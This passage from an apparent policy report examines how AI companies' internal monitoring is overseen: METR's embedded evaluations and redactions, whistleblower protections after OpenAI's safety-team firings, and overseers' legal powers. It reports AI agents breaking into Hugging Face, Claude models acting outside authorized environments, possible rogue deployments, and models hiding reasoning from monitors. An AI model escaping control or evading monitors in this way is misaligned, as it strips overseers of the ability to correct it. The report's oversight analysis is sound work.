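Outsiders could still check part of the argument. METR's published estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmark scores, is that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had hardly sped up, but that the unreleased models make this hard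 to believe. An outsider could therefore reasonably doubt METR's conclusion, even though METR had stronger evidence that it couldn't show. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help competitors move faster. That concern is serious, especially for people who already worry about the pace of AI development. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that merely embarrassed it, and only METR and Anthropic know how well it applies to each redaction. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

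METR's three main publications on company risk in 2026 came out under different terms.

| Publication | What the companies could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact or anonymize their information, or withdraw without notice | Removed some supporting details, and METR did not list them all |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Veto the review or redact any part | Removed nothing |
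| Research acceleration assessment, November 5 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |

The company with the strongest right over a report, a veto, used it least, probably because the October reviewers had seen much less. A team with eleven weeks of access learns many more trade secrets than a reviewer who reads one document. As evaluators get more access to logs and training systems, the public may therefore see more reliable conclusions but a smaller share of the evidence for them.

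The October 15 terms should limit this, because they allow redactions only in narrow categories, whereas in November Anthropic could remove anything that was not public. How much they limit it will depend on how broadly the company reads "information about model architectures." Tamarack could agree in advance never to redact the share of activity a monitor covers, the number and age of the monitor's exemptions, or how many planted tests the reviewers missed. It could still withhold details of an open weakness until somebody had fixed it.

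At least one independent person should also read the unredacted evidence. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI board's safety committee. A committee member can then compare them with the redacted version and ask why a passage was removed, but the public has to trust that someone on the committee does this.

### How good relations shaped a report

METR has been unusually frank about how its relations with companies affect its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

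The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored them. They could not veto the report, which METR considered a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR wrote that the need to keep strong working relationships had influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions along the way:

- Any company could leave without the public learning of it, until it approved the use of its private information.
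- METR objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough, and set that bar relatively high.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

A company's right to leave silently is the most serious of these. Suppose an evaluator studies five companies and finds badly neglected monitors at two. If both withdraw, the report will accurately describe three companies with adequate monitors and omit the other two. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's project, but readers of its report would have had no way to know. An evaluator can easily fix this by announcing at the start which companies have joined.

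Leaving out claims an evaluator can't defend is ordinary good practice, but it becomes a problem if the evaluator holds criticism to a stricter standard than praise. The reluctance to compare companies does more harm than it may seem, because a board or customer can't judge whether 60% coverage is poor without knowing what other operators achieve.

METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer rules about what companies must disclose. A reader commenting beneath the report was harsher, writing, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." That was probably true in the spring, but by the autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in and the public pledges, a company that expelled METR would have had to explain itself. It is uncertain how long that pressure will last.

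### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also thinks the proposal looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. Gyges wrote in mid-September, before either company had published its terms, but the terms answer only some of the criticism.

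METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR might have to do the same if it followed those rules.

The main reply is that few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, and most of them know one another. An evaluator from outside that circle would have fewer friends at Anthropic but might not recognize a misleading test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is also discussing an evaluator's role with Anthropic.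 METR may be hard to replace because experts are scarce, but that isn't a reason to have a particular evaluator assess a former housemate. METR could exclude individuals with close ties to a company from the work on that company.

Another reply is METR's published record. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but called parts of the argument weak and noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of another Anthropic report alongside the updated one, so that readers could see what had changed. The October review was harsher than either.

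How strongly this record supports METR's independence depends on what a captured evaluator would have written. METR's agreement that risk is low is almost no evidence of independence, because an independent evaluator and a captured one would both agree if the risk really were low. Published criticism is better evidence. Suppose an independent evaluator would have written something as critical as the October review with a probability of 60%, and a captured one with a probability of 10%. Starting from even odds, a reader should then be 86% confident that METR is independent. But a company may not mind criticism of its reasoning as long as the review's main finding matches its own conclusion. If a captured evaluator would write such a review 30% of the time, the confidence falls to 67%. A review in which METR rejected one of Anthropic's main conclusions about risk would be stronger evidence.

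Gyges has a strong point about staffing. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need more than 3,000 working years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched for unauthorized access. Embedded evaluators can't replace a monitoring team, but they can check its work by sampling, as a few auditors do with a large company's accounts. Six people may therefore be enough to check whether the register of exemptions is accurate. They would not be enough to also investigate incidents, test new models and study the pace of research, all of which METR has taken on.

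The hardest criticism to answer is that outside evaluators lack authority. METR can't order Anthropic to extend a monitor to a neglected cluster, and its main sanction is to publish. Gyges therefore rejects Amodei's comparison with banking, where the examiners work for a government that can punish the bank. Publication has some force if the company can't stop it. But the company may end an evaluator's access after a harsh report, and an evaluator who expects this may soften the report. Only a law could take the decision about access away from the company.

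Supporters can accept all three criticisms and still prefer embedded evaluators to the alternative, which for now is relying on what the companies say about themselves. After OpenAI dismissed safety staff in the autumn, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) observed that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A partly dependent evaluator with access to the private version of a risk report has already shown that it differed from the public one. The greater danger is that companies or governments will treat such access as sufficient. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title, and the Forum's letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside oversight.

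### How the arrangements compare with the Forum's conditions

These ratings apply the Forum's five conditions to the terms that the companies and evaluators have announced.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly met: no veto and no fee for the November assessment, but close social ties | Mixed: Transluce takes no payment, while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
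| Several evaluators | Partly met: SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, but the October announcement of employee-like access covered only METR | Partly met: four organizations, but all work on alignment and safeguards |
| Transparency | Partly met: narrow redaction categories, which METR has yet to test | Partly met: Transluce can reach the board's committee, but OpenAI's attestation rule limits what Apollo can publish |
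| Protection from retaliation | Weak: Anthropic can't cut a fee that METR doesn't take, but it can end the access | Weak: access soon expires, and OpenAI decides whether to renew it |
| Access equal to senior staff | Mostly met, if practice matches the announcement | Not met, by Transluce's own description |

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to meeting the conditions overall, mainly because it gives evaluators wider access. OpenAI's arrangement has two features that Anthropic should copy if its agreement lacks them: a published list of refused requests and a full, unredacted report for a board committee.

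Both are weak on protection from retaliation, and a single evaluator can do little about that. If METR left a company in protest, a less demanding firm could take its place. Evaluators could agree not to replace one that a company has removed until the removed evaluator has published an account of what happened. Such an agreement might hold while so few organizations are qualified, although competition law could limit what they can agree to. As more firms enter the field, including any that Accenture's investment helps to train, a company will find a replacement more easily.

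## Protecting employees who report problems

A small team of embedded evaluators can check only part of what a company's monitors do, so it depends on employees to say where to look. Often only a few people know about a bad exemption: the engineer who set it, the manager who asked for it, and perhaps a colleague who noticed that some names are never flagged. Even fewer may know that someone read an alert and did not act on it.

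### Routine inspection and complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to oversee federal agencies. With police patrols, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress had good reason to prefer fire alarms, because on patrol it spends much of its time on decisions that bother nobody. An alarm leads it straight to a problem, and citizens and interest groups supply most of the time and money needed to find it.

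Patrols fail when the sample is small or the overseer draws it from an incomplete list. If an overseer examines a random 5% of Tamarack's exemptions each quarter, a single improper exemption has a 19% chance of being selected within a year, and no chance if it is missing from the list.

People at risk can't raise an alarm if they can't tell that anything is wrong. Someone who loses a government benefit knows about it, but the public can't see that a company has switched off a monitor. Outsiders usually notice only after the harm is done. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face break-in, cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Until then, only staff could have raised the alarm.

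Suppose four people at Tamarack know about an improper exemption, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If they then see a colleague lose a job after talking to an evaluator, and each person's chance of reporting falls to 3%, the chance that at least one reports it drops to 11%. The real figure may be lower, because each of the four can wait for another to speak.

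A warning also fails if the person who receives it has a reason to carry on. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the executives added no security measures, according to a passage that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes all concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

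The two employees had reached people who had the power to act but also wanted to meet a release date. Nobody knows whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. In late October OpenAI reported that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the events. That is encouraging, but the engineers who built them already knew what the attack looked like.

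### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

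OpenAI wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers, but did not describe any violation. It also denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

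Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's further reporting on the investigation. In September, an article described a new OpenAI model, Astra, whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, partly in messages set to disappear.

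The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and deny being the source of the Astra article. Each gives a different account of the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and did not complete her request to remove it.
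- Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter, which Chan (2026) describes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, adds that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

These accounts could all be partly true. An employee can raise a valid concern and still break a reasonable rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against someone who has become inconvenient. The disappearing messages are inconclusive. A leaker would use them, but a privacy-minded security researcher might also use them every day, and they remove the evidence that could have cleared an innocent person.

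Outsiders therefore don't know what the three shared, with whom, which rule it broke, or whether OpenAI has treated other staff the same way for doing the same thing. The link to METR comes from Korbak, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI about most of these points on October 29 and gave it until November 13 to answer. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

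The subject of the suspected leak matters for oversight because many AI monitors read a model's written reasoning, and a design that hides more of that reasoning could weaken them. An overseer would want to hear about such a change early, and researchers like these three are the people most likely to know about it.

In their letter, the three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR and included it in the November program, but it also required Apollo to get approval for the employees it talks to. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees approved to talk to Apollo now know that Korbak lost his job and says he was told it was for talking to an evaluator.

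### The laws that protect AI whistleblowers

Suppose an engineer at Tamarack finds that someone has switched off the monitor for senior staff. Her protection depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Court orders and legal fees |
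| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | What they reasonably believe breaks a law or seriously endangers public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to alert the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, a civil penalty, and punitive damages in the worst cases |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief, under each country's law |
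| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill from 2025 | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior | Reinstatement and double back pay |

In California, the engineer probably qualifies for protection if she works on the monitoring team, but she may not if she runs the computing cluster and noticed the gap by accident. She would also struggle to show a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a material risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. She would do better to argue that Tamarack broke the act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The exemption violates the act if Tamarack promised in its framework to monitor all staff,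 but she would have much less to report if it promised only to "use appropriate monitoring". A company can therefore weaken its employees' protection by writing a vague framework.

If the engineer has evidence of a breach but SB 53's protections don't cover her job, she can still rely on an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities or to a superior. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell the directors about reports every quarter. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, Tamarack must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

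New York's section 740 covers more people and does not require a breach of any AI law, but the engineer would still need a reasonable belief that the gap broke some law or posed a specific danger to the public. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, but it gives companies new duties, and section 740 would cover a report that Tamarack had broken one.

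European law protects reports to the widest range of recipients. If the engineer reports to an authority and it takes no appropriate action, usually within three months, she can go public and keep her protection. Tamarack would also have to prove that any punishment had nothing to do with her report. However, the exemption may not break the AI Act. The act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, but it is unclear how far this duty extends to monitoring a company's own executives.

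US federal law has no general protection for AI whistleblowers. If Tamarack were publicly traded and had told investors that it monitored everyone, she might be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of securities fraud. The 2025 bill would help her more, but she would still have to connect the gap to a federal violation or a serious danger. An engineer at most civilian federal agencies who found the same exemption would be better off, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of gross mismanagement and abuse of authority, and she could also go to the agency's inspector general.

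Neither of the two American laws in the table names an outside evaluator such as METR as a protected recipient, and neither does the federal bill. The engineer could safely report a problem to the attorney general but could lose her job for telling the evaluator the same thing. Under the EU directive, a company can get around this by appointing an outside party to run its internal reporting channel, since a report to that party counts as an internal report.

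### What makes people come forward

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, who had the information, accounted for 17% of detections, ahead of the media and industry regulators at 13% each. Auditors and the SEC, which had a formal duty to look for fraud, accounted for 10% and 7%.

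In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities as a result of coming forward.

Rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. The False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies depend heavily on government payments, so their employees can often use the law. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits.

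The comparison is limited because it includes only frauds that came to light, and because health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. The payments in the cases studied averaged about $47 million and came out of recovered money. Switching a monitor back on recovers no money, so Tamarack would need to pay a fixed sum, and only after a second inspector had confirmed the report.

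Reducing the financial risk of reporting may also help. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that workers filed more safety complaints when their states raised unemployment benefits. These benefits are far below an AI engineer's salary, but a company could offer similar protection by promising two years' pay to anyone it dismisses within a year of a good-faith report, unless an outside arbitrator finds that the employee committed serious misconduct.

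Many people seem to care most about whether reporting will do any good. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 2010 for *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). Respondents said that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more to them than their fear of how it would treat them. The survey doesn't contradict the fraud study, because people may understate how much fear and money influence them. But it suggests that OpenAI's response to the two emails could discourage later warnings even without any punishment.

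### Secrecy and a protected channel

AI companies have good reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. A rival may copy within weeks a model design that took years to develop, and details of a monitor's weaknesses could help an attacker. Spying is also a concern. Free Press Journal notes that shortly before the OpenAI dismissals, police had arrested a man accused of bugging a room where the company's executives met. No company could let every employee decide alone which secrets to share, and with whom.

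Broad secrecy rules can also hide problems. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a 2024 open letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. They gave few details of those concerns, partly because of the agreements, so their warning was hard to judge.

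The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. This lets someone who can judge the secret see it without exposing it to competitors. A company can apply the same idea to its AI monitoring systems by naming an overseer and stating in every employment contract that staff may tell that overseer anything about how the systems work. The company then knows where its secrets are going, and employees know beforehand that using this channel breaks no rule.

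At Tamarack, the overseer should be outside management and bound to keep technical secrets. The engineer would need only a reasonable belief that something was wrong to make a report, since requiring proof would push her to search records she has no right to open. The overseer should tell her within a month what it has done.

It is hard to keep a tip confidential when only four people know about an exemption, because an inspector who asks about that exemption alone all but reveals that one of them reported it. The overseer can hide the tip inside a routine inspection by examining 20 exemptions, 19 of them chosen at random. This takes more work and perhaps a few weeks, so it doesn't suit an emergency. It also works only if the overseer inspects this way regularly, whether or not it has received a tip.

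The channel also has to cover employees like Korbak, whose job is to talk to the overseer. Before Tamarack dismisses one of them, or anyone else it knows has used the channel, it should give written reasons to a board committee and let the overseer comment. In a genuine leak, the company could suspend the employee's access the same day and keep paying them until the committee decides. If it needs to search a personal phone, an outside examiner could look only for the suspected documents, without reading private messages or reports to the overseer.

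Complaints sent through such a channel could go unresolved, because the overseer may be slow, captured, or unable to restore the monitor. Tamarack's contracts should therefore state that using the channel never limits anyone's right to go to a regulator, and that employees don't have to wait for the overseer before doing so. The threat of a report to the attorney general also gives Tamarack's executives a reason to answer the overseer promptly.

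## What an overseer can demand, publish and stop

Suppose an engineer tells Tamarack's overseer that a research team has been exempt from monitoring since spring. What happens next depends on the overseer's powers, which form a rough ladder:

1. Ask Tamarack why the exemption exists.
2. See the register, the logs and the settings directly.
3. Publish what it found.
4. Require a written answer by a fixed date.
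5. Order Tamarack to end the exemption.
6. Stop the team's agents until the monitor covers them.
7. Penalize the company or the people responsible.

An overseer can have a stronger power but lack a weaker one. California's attorney general can sue Tamarack for a penalty but has no routine way to read its logs. An embedded evaluator may read the logs every day but can't require anyone to answer questions.

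An overseer's strongest powers matter even when it doesn't use them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that bank supervisors rely on letters and warnings far more often than on withdrawing a license, and that a warning has little force if the bank doubts an order will follow. The paper's cautionary example is Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

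### Where today's overseers stand

| Overseer | Strongest powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Every rung, inside the company | Directors depend on managers for information |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board; may ask for outside review of a risk report | Acts on a monitor only through others |
| Embedded evaluators | See records and publish | Cannot require an answer or a correction |
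| California's attorney general | Sues for penalties and court orders | Usually acts after a breach or harm |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demands documents and testimony; sues | Must show unfair or deceptive conduct |
| EU AI Office | Demands documents, tests models, orders changes or withdrawal, and fines | Covers models offered in the EU |

A board can use any power on the ladder, but only on problems it hears about. Some boards have also defined their safety powers narrowly. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so the power to halt a release would not have applied to them.

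Anthropic's Trust is further from the company's daily work. Its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, but a company of the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the Trust's board seats, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Choosing new directors is a slow and drastic response to a neglected monitor. Asking for an outside review is quicker, but the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 risk report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, under terms that let Anthropic veto at least one of the reviews. Managers might have found a veto harder to use if the Trust had commissioned the work.

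### What current law requires

No law in California, New York or the EU sets a minimum share of internal AI activity that a company must monitor. The AI laws in these places mostly require companies to manage severe risks and report serious incidents.

| Law | Internal monitoring | Incident reports | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and follow it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
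| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar published framework | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions |

SB 53 also makes large developers send California's emergency services office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. The office does not receive the records behind those summaries.

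SB 53's definition of a reportable incident has a large gap, because it does not include a manager turning off the monitor. It does include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's eleven-month exemption for contractors would probably not have been reportable in itself, since the company found no serious harm.

The EU AI Office has the widest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear how far these powers cover a company's monitoring of its own staff. The EU's code of practice lets a company skip outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones, a generous exception while few exist.

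Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and have a qualified outsider review them. In the accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) adds that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passes a strong federal law.

### The bills before Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It would require every large developer to get a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their framework and risk monitoring are good enough, including for internal use.

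The bill would fill the biggest gap in embedded evaluators' powers. The evaluator would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say in writing what it will do about each recommendation, and the evaluator another seven to say whether that is adequate. But the company could apparently say it will do nothing without breaking the law, unless Commerce's rules require corrections. The company would also still choose its evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did. Licensing would screen out the worst candidates, and Commerce could revoke a license, but the company could still pick the most lenient licensed firm.

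The FRONTIER Act would allow heavier penalties than California's SB 53. Both set a maximum of $1 million per violation, but the FRONTIER Act counts each day separately, so an exemption that broke Tamarack's published framework for eleven months could cost Tamarack about $330 million.

Anthropic circulated a rival draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The risk would also have to meet SB 53's casualty or damage threshold.

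| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate? | Organizations that Commerce has licensed | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Can Commerce set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| Who may block a model? | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Much the same, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

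In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds the draft much weaker, though he credits its provisions on company security and containment failures. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would also have to weigh the harm to the developer from blocking a model, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

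Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, though the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects the comparison Cimino drew with workplace safety and chemical risks. Some AI accidents can't be undone, so Mowshowitz wants the government to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards.

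Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order at once, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. The safeguards are weakest in the first 45 days, which is a long time for a company whose income depends on one model. During that period, the company's hearing would be before the secretary or someone the secretary chose, and courts could hear only constitutional claims.

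Neither bill's power to block a model would help Tamarack's overseer, because leaving a team unmonitored rarely creates an imminent risk of catastrophe. The right to a written answer matters more for ordinary monitoring failures, and only the FRONTIER Act clearly provides it.

As a third approach, senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026)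 asks for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government, and opposes replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the House bill as pending in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A name, a stop and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues think people lose control of AI gradually, by delegating one decision after another until no one is in a position to say no. They propose three measures against this and argue that nobody needs to wait for a law.

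First, an overseer can demand that every consequential decision have a named owner. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record must show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether it can still be reversed. The outcome is added later. A public summary names the owner, but the challenger's name stays confidential.

The second is a supervisor inside the company who can stop any action on a short, public list: starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed environment. A common fund pays the supervisor's team, and the company can't dismiss the supervisor.

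The third is a pair of published figures for each new generation of models, showing how long the company took to build it and how long an independent team took to check it. The company also states in advance which checks it must finish before the next big step. A short checking time can warn of a poor review but doesn't prove one.

A company can publish the records and clocks on its own, without revealing how its models work. Giving an overseer the power to stop something requires a contract with an outside body, and eventually a law to make that power last.

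Suppose Tamarack's head of research wants to exempt a team of twelve from monitoring for six weeks because the monitor is slowing their work. Tamarack already requires a second approver and an end date. The named record adds a written challenge from someone whose pay doesn't depend on the answer, and an owner whom outsiders can question later. It would help less against an accident like Anthropic's contractor exemption, because nobody had made a decision that could be recorded.

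The supervisor could not stop this exemption, because exemptions are not on the list. Tamarack should add them, since they are among the least disruptive things to stop. Halting a large training run can waste expensive computing time, whereas a team refused an exemption can keep working, only more slowly. If the supervisor is wrong, Tamarack can grant the exemption the next day.

The time measures need adapting too. For exemptions, the useful measure is the number of days before an independent person examines one. If Tamarack grants 30 a month and the supervisor can check 20, the backlog reaches 120 after a year, and a new exemption waits six months. A six-week exemption would then expire long before anyone checked it. Tamarack could announce beforehand that it will grant no new exemptions while any has gone unchecked for more than 30 days.

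The evidence for these measures is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty older safeguards, such as referees and second signatures, and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Because the list includes only safeguards that survived, we can't tell from it how many rules that began the same way failed to become established. They acknowledge that none of the theories they draw on shows the measures will work. Public naming may tempt executives to have a junior employee sign, so Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that the named person be senior.

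### Using power after the fact

So far, officials have mostly used their powers after incidents, starting with the weakest. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins by Claude models and asked for the logs. Anthropic replied two weeks later but did not provide them. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized environment in the past year. He set a new deadline of September 15.

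The doubts Casar raised in his letter about Anthropic's count proved right when the company later discovered a fourth incident. He also pointed out that outsiders can't evaluate Anthropic's assurance about its safeguards while it withholds the logs. But a single member of the House can only ask for answers. Compelling them takes a subpoena, which usually comes from a committee, and Casar's party is in the minority in the current House.

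The Federal Trade Commission can compel AI companies to provide information. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which suits cases where a company has told the public something untrue about its monitors but is a poor fit where a company monitors badly and has made no promises about its monitoring.

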